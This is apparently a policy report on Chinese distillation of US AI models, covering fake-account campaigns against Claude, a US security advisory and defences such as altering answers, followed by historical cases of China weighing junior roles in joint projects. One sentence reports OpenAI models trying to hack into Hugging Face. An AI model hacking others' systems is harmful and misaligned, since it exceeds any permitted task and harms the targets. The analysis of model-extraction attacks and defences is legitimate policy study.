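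Even a small number of a model's answers can be worth collecting. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

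Distillation does not replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, and the student still needs chips to train and run on. The student learns only what the teacher displays. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, and The Decoder suggests that this is why Kimi K3 did so much worse in hacking tests than in general ones. That is plausible, but blocking may not work reliably. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models.

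### What American companies and agencies observed

OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and had found new ways to disguise it, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that it had found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it traced to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

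In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

| Anthropic's announcement | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
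|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million |
| September | All five campaigns | nearly 200 million |

The rows may overlap, because the September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026.

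Anthropic saw the accounts, questions and answers directly, but it inferred who was behind them from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same users. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The evidence that the purpose was distillation is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

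No American company could see what happened to the answers afterwards, so Anthropic's claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models is an inference. The claim also suits Anthropic's interests, because the company sells competing models and supports export controls. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, so that campaign alone is weak evidence of how DeepSeek became competitive.

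Three US security agencies went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies based this claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models.

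The advisory also gets dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 is more credible. But Fable 5 came out less than six weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training.

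The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The documents that Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation as a technique, without telling companies to use American models. When American officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the accusations to American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

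Distillation is legal and common, and American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to train competitors, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

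Training compute offers a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, general progress between the two releases explains a factor of about 1.7. The remaining factor of nearly seven could come from distillation, good engineering or extra computation that OpenAI used for things the index does not measure. Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

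DeepSeek's own estimate falls between the two positions. If the lag would be nine months without distillation and is three to six months with it, distillation removes between a third and two thirds of the gap. That is a large effect, but without distillation China would still be nine months behind the frontier, closer than most of the countries that Forethought would invite as founders.

Distillation is one of several ways China gains from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer list it with smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers. They single it out because it may matter a great deal and because American companies can act against it.

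### The crackdown and the nine-month forecast

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A day later, the White House promised to share information with American developers and help coordinate their defences. The September advisory recommended that companies watch for suspicious use and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the data less useful. China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

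In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data that distillers harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. If exchanges fell in the same proportion, a 99% cut from the September total would leave 2 million, while a 90% cut would leave about 20 million, more than the number that alarmed Anthropic in February.

Developers can also switch teacher models. By December, many Chinese companies had turned to Google's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. In July, Uren (2026) had predicted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the United States would not be able to stop distillation. So far he looks right, though a developer loses something when it has to use its second-choice teacher.

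Z.ai's trouble with GLM-5.5 is the first sign that distillation defences are hampering Chinese labs. According to The News International, the defences had already delayed the model's development before the new limits on rented chips took effect. Now that both are in place, it will be hard to tell their effects apart. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, American officials could credit the defences, the chip rules or both.

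The nine-month forecast assumes that American companies cut off distillation completely, which they have not done. It also covers only distillation. If China lost its rented chips as well, the lag could exceed nine months.

### What China gains from open release

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download the weights of leading models. This makes distillation more valuable to China as a whole, because once one developer acquires an ability and publishes the weights, all the others can use it. American companies would therefore have to stop every Chinese distiller to keep that ability out of China.

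Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points on Epoch AI's index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the four-month average may understate the lag. American companies also publish weights, but usually for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored nine points below GPT-5, which came out two days later.

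Openly released Chinese models attract users abroad who might not trust a service run from Beijing. These users can run the model on their own computers, keep their data, and adapt the model to their language or industry. Some of them publish their improvements, which Chinese developers can use for free. Nobody can count these users accurately, since many people download models they never run, and copies on private servers leave no public record.

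Control can matter to users as much as price. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI models that tried to hack into it. A government with little money and no AI industry has a similar reason to value a model that no foreign company can switch off. If that model comes from China, Beijing gains standing as a provider and perhaps some support in international bodies where every state has a vote.

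The companies have less reason to give away models that cost a great deal to train, and a firm that catches up may prefer to sell access. Alibaba already does this with some of its best models. Epoch lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through an API. Meta, long the main American advocate of open weights, also released Muse Spark only through an API in April.

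Chinese developers had not generally retreated from open weights as of the summer. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 as an open-weight model in April, and it scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model on Epoch's index as of September, is also open-weight. Alibaba has withheld some models, but until then other countries could still get the best capabilities China had published. A company could have a better model that it has not announced.

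### How copying affects the decision to join

A weaker state that can easily copy the leader's models has less reason to join. In the earlier example, staying out was worth 5 to the weaker state, so it needed 80% confidence in the leader to join. If staying out were worth −1 without distillation, it would need only 70%.

The United States can take that option away without offering China anything, and it is trying to. Losing the option should make membership more attractive to China, unless the crackdown also convinces Beijing that Washington will use any advantage it gets. China's threat of countermeasures suggests that it sees the crackdown as hostile, so the crackdown may reduce both the confidence China would need to join and the confidence it has.

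A joint project would find it harder than a company does to prevent distillation, because the access that attracts members is also what a distiller needs. Forethought would let even obedient non-members use the project's models in a restricted form. With generous access, China could collect the models' answers and use them to keep its own programme going in case it left. To prevent that, the project would have to ration access or monitor how members used it, and China would then get less for its money.

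China could offer to stop distilling US models as part of a deal. Washington would value that concession more while some distillation still gets past its defences than it would once those defences work. So China has a reason to bargain with it early, as it does with its position in chips.

The effect on open releases depends on how much compute the project allows for training outside it. MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid repeating the training of Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2, which took about six and four times that much, so it would end China's open releases near the frontier. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is more than 170 times what Kimi K2.5 took, so China could keep training and publishing models of that size. Those models would fall further behind the project's own every year, especially if the project let nobody distil its models.

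Limiting computation is also a poor way to stop copying, since distillation lets a student model gain ability with less computation. To keep others from approaching its abilities, a project would have to control its models' outputs and perhaps the release of weights. It would also have a safety reason to restrict weights. AISI warns that the hacking abilities of open models create a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse, because nobody can recall a published model.

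If China gave up open releases, it would lose its role as an alternative AI provider as well as technology. Poorer countries would get their AI from the main provider, a project run mostly by Americans in which China was one shareholder. Beijing would probably see that as a loss of rank, even if Chinese companies made more money.

But China's open releases also give it leverage. If any country can download a model four months behind the frontier, the states the project wants to recruit, such as Brazil or Indonesia, have less reason to accept its rules in return for access. Washington could gain more from ending these releases than from any money China might invest, and might offer China better voting terms in return.

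### Whether a country that copies can ever lead

There is some support for the opposing argument that distillation cannot replace membership because a student model can acquire only the abilities its teacher already has. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in April that copied models do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

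Kimi K3 fell from third place in the Artificial Analysis ranking in July to ninth by mid-September. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) attributes the fall to new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The fall adds only weak support to the argument about copying, because any model drops when competitors release new ones and its developer does not.

A student can overtake its teacher when something other than the teacher can check its answers, such as a test that runs a program or a computer that verifies a proof. Suppose imitation raises the student's success rate on a hard problem from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5. It now finds 40 times as many correct solutions in the same number of attempts, and it can train on those, some of which may be better than the teacher's. A developer can also combine the strengths of several teachers, which the American agencies believe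 Chinese companies try to do.

This kind of practice takes a lot of computing power, which China lacks. Copying is therefore more likely to keep China close behind than to put it ahead, except in a few fields where it chooses to concentrate its chips.

In deciding whether to join, China may find a model close to the frontier good enough. A government that wants useful AI, a functioning industry and some protection against coercion needs a model good enough to keep the United States from doing as it likes, even if it is not the best in the world. At present, a model four to nine months behind is probably sufficient.

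Distillation would stop shortening the lag if the leader stopped selling its best models. A distiller can copy only what it can access, and American companies already keep some abilities and some models to themselves. If a project automated AI research without giving outsiders access to its models, China might have nothing new to copy during the months when the gap grew fastest.

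## Joint projects in which China was offered a lesser role

Since the 1950s, China has accepted lesser roles in other countries' projects more often than it has refused them, though it did not agree in any of the main cases to stop its own work in the same field. The Soviet Union came closest to asking for that when it urged Mao Zedong to rely on Soviet nuclear weapons, but China built its own.

### Soviet help with the bomb

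Mao brought up nuclear weapons with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in October 1954. In a 2012 working paper based on Chinese and Russian archives, the historians Shen and Xia report that Khrushchev advised him to spend money on China's economy instead, because Soviet weapons already protected China. Khrushchev did offer a small research reactor. Mao accepted it, and three months later the Communist Party leadership approved a weapons programme.

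In 1956, eleven socialist countries founded a nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China paid 20%, and the rules entitled every member to the results. Wang Ganchang, one of China's leading physicists, later became vice director. Chinese scientists who worked there praised it, and Shen and Xia credit it with providing much of the theory and many of the people behind China's nuclear bomb. So China has accepted a minority share in a laboratory in a stronger country, though that country was an ally and China kept its own institutes.

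Direct help with weapons came more slowly. When China asked for help with missiles in 1956, Moscow offered little more than teaching, including university places for 50 students. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the missile programme, was very disappointed. According to a Chinese report, the country would need at least seven or eight years on those terms before it could begin missile research and production. At this stage China mainly feared staying behind, and it prepared to continue alone while still asking for more help.

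The Soviet Union improved its offer because Khrushchev needed political support. He had just defeated his rivals in the Soviet leadership, Mao backed him, and Shen and Xia believe that he gave nuclear help in return. Under the defence technology agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union would help China build a complete atomic industry, sell it equipment for enriching uranium, and supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

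China signed the agreement even though its access was second-rate. Soviet specialists could lecture only on a bomb designed in 1951, and each could cover only the part he had worked on. Moscow refused to share a more advanced design. Nie thought the Soviets meant to stay well ahead by letting China copy outdated equipment. But China owned what it received, the plants stood on its territory, and its own staff learned to run them. A former head of the physics institute in Beijing recalled that the number of its nuclear physicists grew from about 60 to 6,000 in two and a half years.

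### The radio station and the submarine fleet

In April 1958, the Soviet defence minister proposed jointly building a 110-million-rouble radio station on China's coast to communicate with submarines in the Pacific. *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) puts the Soviet share at 70%, while China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, spoke of 70 million roubles from Moscow and 40 million from Beijing.

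China wanted the station but, despite being poor, turned down at least 70 million roubles of Soviet money to avoid having a co-owner. Mao insisted that China pay for and own the whole station, and that both countries use it. When Khrushchev came to Beijing that July, he accepted Chinese ownership but still offered credit. According to the Soviet record, the Wilson Center's *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong* (1958), Mao replied that if Khrushchev insisted on assistance, China would not build the station at all.

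The fleet caused a worse quarrel. China had asked for help building submarines and other ships. On 21 July, the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, told Mao that Moscow proposed a joint fleet instead, with each side owning half and bases along China's coast. Mao asked who would be in charge, and Yudin could not answer.

Mao summoned Yudin again the next morning. The University of Maryland's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958) records Mao asking sarcastically whether Moscow would also like joint ownership of China's army, industry and schools. He recalled the four joint companies that Stalin had set up in China, the Soviet base at Port Arthur, and Soviet influence in Manchuria and Xinjiang. He said China would eventually build its own submarines, so it was not in its interest to "play a minor role". Premier Zhou Enlai added that the whole Politburo agreed.

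China would have owned half of the fleet, so on paper its role was not minor. Mao evidently assumed that the side with the technology would command the fleet regardless of who owned what share. If Beijing reasoned the same way about a joint AI project, raising China's share of the votes from 23% to 50% would achieve little unless Chinese staff also had some control over the machines.

Mao offered the Soviet Union the use of every Chinese port in wartime, provided that Chinese forces could also operate from Soviet ports such as Vladivostok and that any Soviet troops in China served under Chinese command. He said China might never use its right to enter Soviet territory, but the treaty had to include it because equality was at stake. This is unusually direct evidence that a Chinese leader valued status for its own sake. In its introduction to the Chinese documents, the Wilson Center also interprets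 the quarrel as a refusal to be treated as a junior partner.

Khrushchev denied that he had proposed a joint fleet and blamed Yudin for garbling the message. He told Mao that a fleet with two owners could not fight because somebody had to command it. Pantsov and Pivovarov point out that nobody knows what Khrushchev told Yudin. Khrushchev later recalled that Soviet leaders had wanted a submarine base on the Chinese coast and would have offered China one in the Arctic. Mao may therefore have rejected an offer that Moscow never meant to make. His reasons are still informative because he believed the offer was real when he gave them.

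Refusing a joint fleet with the Soviet Union left China without nuclear submarines for years. China had asked for Soviet help because it could not build them itself, and it did not launch its first one until 1970. Mao had told Khrushchev that China would rather go without them for ten thousand years than agree to a joint fleet.

The site of the project also mattered, because Soviet officers would have worked permanently in Chinese ports, which recalled a century of foreign bases. A laboratory in the United States would not put foreigners on Chinese soil, so Beijing would object less strongly to the laboratory itself than it did to the fleet. The fleet is a closer parallel for the inspectors who would have to enter Chinese data centres to check that nobody was training forbidden models. Mao's answer on the radio station suggests that China might tolerate foreigners using or having access to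 a facility that it owned outright, especially if Chinese inspectors had the same rights abroad.

### How Moscow withdrew its help

The nuclear agreement began to fail within a year. In August 1958, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting Soviet leaders, who then felt obliged to threaten nuclear retaliation on China's behalf. Soon afterwards, China acquired an unexploded American Sidewinder missile. It was slow to hand the missile over to the Soviet Union, and when the missile arrived, its heat-seeking sensor was missing. According to Shen and Xia, Khrushchev decided to hold back the model bomb. Soviet officials told the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for it, then found fault with the storeroom, while the model waited in sealed railway cars.

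The formal refusal came 20 months after the agreement, in Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959). The Soviet Union was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and its leaders feared that news of the transfer would wreck the talks. They proposed waiting about two years before deciding what to do. They argued that China would not need the design data sooner because it could not yet produce the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. They also warned that if the three powers signed a ban, a Chinese test would give the West an excuse to abandon it. They said Soviet nuclear weapons would defend the whole socialist camp in the meantime.

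This was a kind of commitment problem that two-player bargaining models leave out. It arose because the Soviet Union had found a more valuable deal with a third party, and China's programme was an obstacle to that deal, not because the Soviet Union had suddenly grown stronger than China. A Chinese government in a joint AI project would have similar reasons to worry about bargains between Washington and its allies, particularly if the charter let the founders amend the treaty by themselves.

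Moscow had reasonable grounds for doubt too. In 1958 it asked China to support a ban on nuclear tests and production, and China did not answer. When it asked about nuclear proliferation the next year, Beijing replied that it expected the Soviet Union to deliver the promised equipment. China wanted Khrushchev to arm it but would not tell him when it planned to use force. According to a Russian account that Shen and Xia cite, he feared that China would drag him into a war with the United States.

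In July 1960 Khrushchev withdrew the roughly 1,500 Soviet specialists still in China. In *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party* (1960), he told East Germany's ruling party that Chinese officials were lobbying the specialists against Soviet policy and rejecting their technical advice as outdated. The last nuclear specialists had left by 23 August, taking important blueprints with them, although some let Chinese colleagues keep documents. Of the 30 nuclear projects Moscow had promised to help build, nine were complete by September. Another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

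China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, a little over five years after the Soviet letter. Zhou had planned for eight years. The project was code-named 596 for June 1959, the month of the letter. A Soviet diplomat who had served in Beijing later called the decision to withhold the model a blunder, because it came too late to stop China and left Moscow with no leverage.

China probably gained from the arrangement even though its partner broke the central promise. It lost time on unfinished plants but kept the finished ones, the training and the documents. Under the participation condition, China had reason to join even without much confidence in Moscow, because the gain was large and the loss from betrayal was modest. If a project required China to close its frontier laboratories before it received anything lasting, the gain would be modest and the loss from betrayal large.

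Mao even told Yudin that getting everything China asked for would leave it worse off, because China would have to work harder if Moscow held back. Some of this was bravado, as Moscow had just refused to provide submarines on his terms. But Chinese officials could make the same argument against relying on an American project, however generous its terms.

### Galileo and ITER

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, gave China another chance to buy into a technology with military uses. The alternative, GPS, belongs to the US armed forces, so countries that depend on it risk losing the signal in a war. The European Union wanted money and access to the Chinese market. China pledged €200 million in 2003, and the European commissioner responsible for Galileo spoke of a "substantial financial stake-holding", according to CORDIS's *Council endorses China's participation in Galileo*.

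The Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) gave China much less access than a full partner would have. China could take part in research, manufacturing and the market for civil services, but the encrypted government signal, the system's security features and all classified information would require a separate agreement. A joint steering committee could advise and recommend, and would normally meet once a year. China might also need permission from Galileo's security authority to export sensitive equipment.

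China's national remote sensing centre joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body that managed Galileo's development, in October 2004. Times Higher Education's *China and Europe* reports that only €70 million of China's pledge was for the development phase. Votes in the body were proportional to contributions, according to EUR-Lex. Development was expected to cost about €1.1 billion, so even if the whole €70 million had counted, China would have had only about 6% of the votes. EU governments also oversaw the body through a supervisory board of their own.

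The Joint Undertaking, in which China held 6% of the votes, closed at the end of 2006, and its work passed to an EU agency in which China had no vote. By 2007, China had lost its part in major decisions, according to the trade column *Brussels View*, which attributes the loss to European security concerns and the collapse of the plan to finance Galileo partly with private money. The column does not separate the two causes. China lost its say either way, but if financing was the main cause, this was more because Europe redesigned the project than because it betrayed China.

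China was already building its own alternative, BeiDou, when it paid for a place in Galileo. It had launched the first BeiDou satellites in 2000, and the 2003 treaty mentions the "advanced state" of Chinese satellite navigation, "notably the Beidou programme". Exclusion from Galileo was therefore not why China started BeiDou, though it must have strengthened the case for making the system global. BeiDou began regular service in Asia and the Pacific in 2012 and worldwide in 2020. It used frequencies that Europe wanted for its own government signal, which led to years of negotiation.

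China's participation in ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has been much more durable. China joined the talks in 2003 and signed the treaty in 2006 with the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

| Terms | Galileo | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| China's contribution | €200 million pledged | 9.1% of construction, mostly as components |
| Largest partner's share | The EU and the European Space Agency paid nearly everything else | EU, 45.5% |
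| Votes | In proportion to contributions | Unanimity on the most important decisions, weighted votes on many others |
| Access to know-how | Civil parts only | Results of the project, for all members |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Not in the first ten years, and the construction share remains due |

The construction estimate in 2006 was about €5 billion, which made China's share worth roughly €450 million. Estimates have since passed €20 billion, and the same share would now be worth more than €1.8 billion. China has stayed in the project despite the cost overruns and a delay in the start of research operations to 2034.

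The ITER treaty explains much of China's patience. China can block the budget despite its small share, and members share the project's inventions with one another for publicly funded fusion research. Members also learn by building parts of the reactor. Six of the seven made superconducting cable for its magnets, which was an inefficient way to buy cable but helped spread the skill of making it. China also remains free to build reactors at home. Its EAST reactor in Hefei began operating in 2006, and it has since begun building a larger one nearby, which it plans to complete in 2027.

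Fusion energy has little immediate military value, however, and nobody expects ITER to give its host a sudden advantage over the other members. A member that distrusts France can wait for the results without worrying about what happens in the meantime. That would not be true of a laboratory automating AI research. ITER therefore shows that China will accept a 9% share when the terms are good and the stakes are low, but not whether the same terms would be enough when the stakes are high.

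### The WTO, the IMF and the AIIB

China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 is the most important case in which it accepted unequal terms from a group where the United States had the most influence. Every WTO member has one vote, and members normally decide by consensus, so China was junior only in its obligations. It promised to cap its average tariff at about 10%, far below the ceilings that Brazil and India had accepted. For 12 years, other members could restrict surges of Chinese goods under a looser rule that applied only to China. For 15 years, they could use prices from other countries to decide whether China was selling goods too cheaply, which made high anti-dumping duties easier to justify.

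Chinese critics of joining the World Trade Organization feared that foreign companies would ruin state firms and farmers. Premier Zhu Rongji offered large concessions in Washington in April 1999, but President Clinton turned them down and American negotiators published them. In May, American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Beijing still signed an accession deal with the United States that November. It is unlikely to have trusted Washington much at the time, so trust in the leading country was not a condition for accepting.

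Joining the World Trade Organization gave China more than trade. It also offered protection from American decisions. Until then, Congress had been able to vote every year on whether Chinese goods would keep normal tariffs. Membership brought permanent normal tariffs and a court-like process for settling disputes in an organization of more than 140 members. China's goods exports rose from about $270 billion in 2001 to $1.2 trillion in 2009, when it became the world's largest exporter. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but probably few Chinese leaders regretted the bargain.

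WTO rules protected China less after it became a serious rival to the United States, which imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018. A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that the tariffs broke the rules, but the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. China remained a member and kept the gains from twenty years of growth, much as it had kept its Soviet training after 1960. A negotiator offering similar legal guarantees for AI would have to explain why they would survive American opposition.

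China complained that it had too few votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2010 it held just under 4% of them while producing about 9% of the world's output. IMF members agreed that year to raise its share to about 6%, but the change needed American approval, which Congress withheld until December 2015. The United States kept more than 16% of the votes, enough to block decisions that require 85%.

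China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain and Germany, which joined against American advice. China had about 26% of the votes, and the most important decisions needed 75%, so it could block them alone. China had given itself much the same veto that it resented the United States having at the IMF, which is good evidence that Beijing understands and values that power.

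The delay at the IMF was one reason for the new bank. China also had large savings to invest, construction companies looking for work, and a small vote in the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States lead. It stayed in the IMF, and has kept 6% of the votes there and 26% at the AIIB. It can easily do both because lending money through one institution does not prevent a country from belonging to another. A joint AI project that limited training outside the project would force China to choose between joining and pursuing its own.

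### The space station it could not join

The United States never invited China to join the International Space Station. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special approval, mainly because members of Congress feared that China would acquire technology with military uses. China completed its own three-module station, Tiangong, in 2022.

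Tiangong came out of a crewed space programme that China approved in 1992, 19 years before the law. The ban removed an alternative to that plan but did not prompt it. China also had decades to carry out the plan, and the United States gained no decisive advantage from having a station first. The case does not show whether China would have accepted a junior role in the American-led station, because China never had to decide.

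### Why China accepted some offers and refused others

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, especially for trust, because only the Soviet cases have transcripts of Chinese leaders explaining their reasoning.

| Offer | Military value | Could China go alone? | Access to know-how | Trust in the leader | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet protection instead of a bomb, 1954–59 | Very high | Slowly | Little | Fair, then falling | Refused |
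| Dubna, 1956 | Indirect | Slowly | Full results | Fair | Joined |
| Defence technology, 1957 | Very high | Slowly | Broad but dated | Fair | Accepted |
| Joint radio station, 1958 | High | With technical help | Some | Falling | Refused joint ownership, offered joint use |
| Joint fleet, 1958 | Very high | Not for years | Unclear | Falling | Refused |
| WTO, 2001 | Low | At a high cost | Indirect | Low | Joined |
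| Galileo, 2003 | High | Yes, in time | Civil parts only | Fair | Joined |
| ITER, 2006 | Low | Partly | Full results | Fair | Joined |

China eagerly accepted the 1957 agreement on atomic bombs, so military value does not explain its decisions by itself. Neither does its ability to do without a partner, since it turned down the fleet when it had no prospect of nuclear submarines and joined Galileo when it already had navigation satellites in orbit. Trust mattered less than one might expect, because most of the bargains China accepted would have left it with something useful even if the leader had broken its word.

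Access to know-how fits these cases better. China accepted small shares at Dubna and ITER, where it could learn from the whole project, and outdated Soviet designs that were still better than its own. But it also joined Galileo, where its access was limited, perhaps because €200 million was a cheap way to learn what it could.

The clearest difference between the offers China refused and those it accepted is whether it would keep an independent capability. China refused to let Soviet protection replace its own bomb, or a joint fleet replace its own fleet. It usually joined when it could also keep building its own capability. Most proposals for a joint AI project are closer to the offers it refused, because they limit what members may train at home. Forethought's relatively high limit might resemble Galileo at first and become more like the joint fleet as the frontier advanced, while MAGIC's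 would resemble the fleet from the start.

### How much the record says about China today

These cases are not a fair sample of the offers China might receive. Governments seldom make an offer they expect the other side to refuse, and they may not make one if they fear giving away technology, as with the space station. The offers that reached Beijing were therefore probably easier to accept than a typical one would be, which makes the acceptances weaker evidence of how China would respond to other offers. The refusals may also seem wiser than they were, because China later succeeded alone in the famous cases. It has had less success with jet engines, and its C919 airliner still uses engines from a French-American company.

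The surviving evidence is also uneven. Soviet and Chinese archives have released detailed records of the 1958 quarrels, including Mao's angry remarks, but records of Chinese deliberations about Galileo and ITER remain closed. There is no equivalent transcript of an official deciding that a 9% share of the ITER fusion reactor was worthwhile. Mao also had more personal control over the 1958 decision than most leaders do, although the Politburo backed him.

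The terms China accepted in 2001 or 2003 are a poor guide to what it would sign today, because it is far stronger now than in any of the cases in which it accepted unequal terms. At market exchange rates, its economy was about an eighth the size of the American one when it joined the WTO and almost two thirds the size in 2024. It created its own bank and navigation system as it grew, which suggests that it would now expect at least a veto in any important new institution.

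In AI chips, however, China is still far behind the leader, as it was in nuclear technology in 1958. It replaced Soviet nuclear help within about five years because Moscow had already delivered the essential training and much of the industrial plant. The suppliers of chipmaking equipment stopped selling China their most advanced machines before it had learned to build them. Beijing could still refuse a junior role, as Mao did, but it would have less of the necessary industry than he had and perhaps much less time.

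## Other trailing powers offered a lesser share

During the twentieth century, Japan, Britain, Western Europe and Russia each accepted a lesser share in a US-led arrangement, while the Soviet Union twice refused such an offer. The states that accepted were American allies or could not afford to compete. Of these offers, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union refused, most resembles a joint AI project with a ban on outside work.

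### Japan and the naval ratio

Japan came out of the First World War with the world's third-largest navy and a plan for a fleet of sixteen modern capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then determined control of the sea. By 1921 the navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget. The United States was also building sixteen capital ships and had a far larger economy, so Japan could expect to fall further behind the longer the race went on.

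At a conference in Washington that winter, the American government proposed that everyone scrap ships and fix the tonnage of capital ships at 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. The preamble, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), mentions a wish to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament".

The Japanese navy thought a 60% share was too small to be safe. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% stronger than the defending one. Ten American units would be 67% stronger than six Japanese ones but only 43% stronger than seven, so the navy had wanted 70%.

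In return for accepting less, Japan got a ban on new fortifications in the western Pacific. Article XIX of the treaty, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, required the three powers to leave bases and fortifications as they were in many of their Pacific possessions. The United States could not turn Guam or the Philippines into a base for its battle fleet, though it could still build in Hawaii. Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong but could fortify Singapore. Japan gave up new fortifications in Taiwan and several island chains, but not in its home islands.

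The ban was valuable to Japan because of the distances involved. By a naval rule of thumb, a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it sailed from its base. Ten American units sailing from Hawaii, about 3,350 nautical miles from Tokyo, would arrive with the strength of 6.65, only 11% more than Japan's six. From a fortified Guam, 1,350 miles away, they would arrive with the strength of 8.65, which is 24% more than even seven Japanese units. On this rough arithmetic, the ban made Japan safer with a fleet 60% the size of America's than it would have been with 70% and no ban. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, also concludes that the ban made Japan the dominant military power in the region.

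Some Japanese leaders understood that the naval treaty was a good bargain for Japan. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, the chief delegate, recognised that its limits would also make the American fleet less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, calling it "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

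Japan might have got more if it had kept its instructions secret. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and learned that the delegates could accept 60% if they had to, so the American side held out for that figure. China would run the same risk if it negotiated with a country whose AI models are better at hacking.

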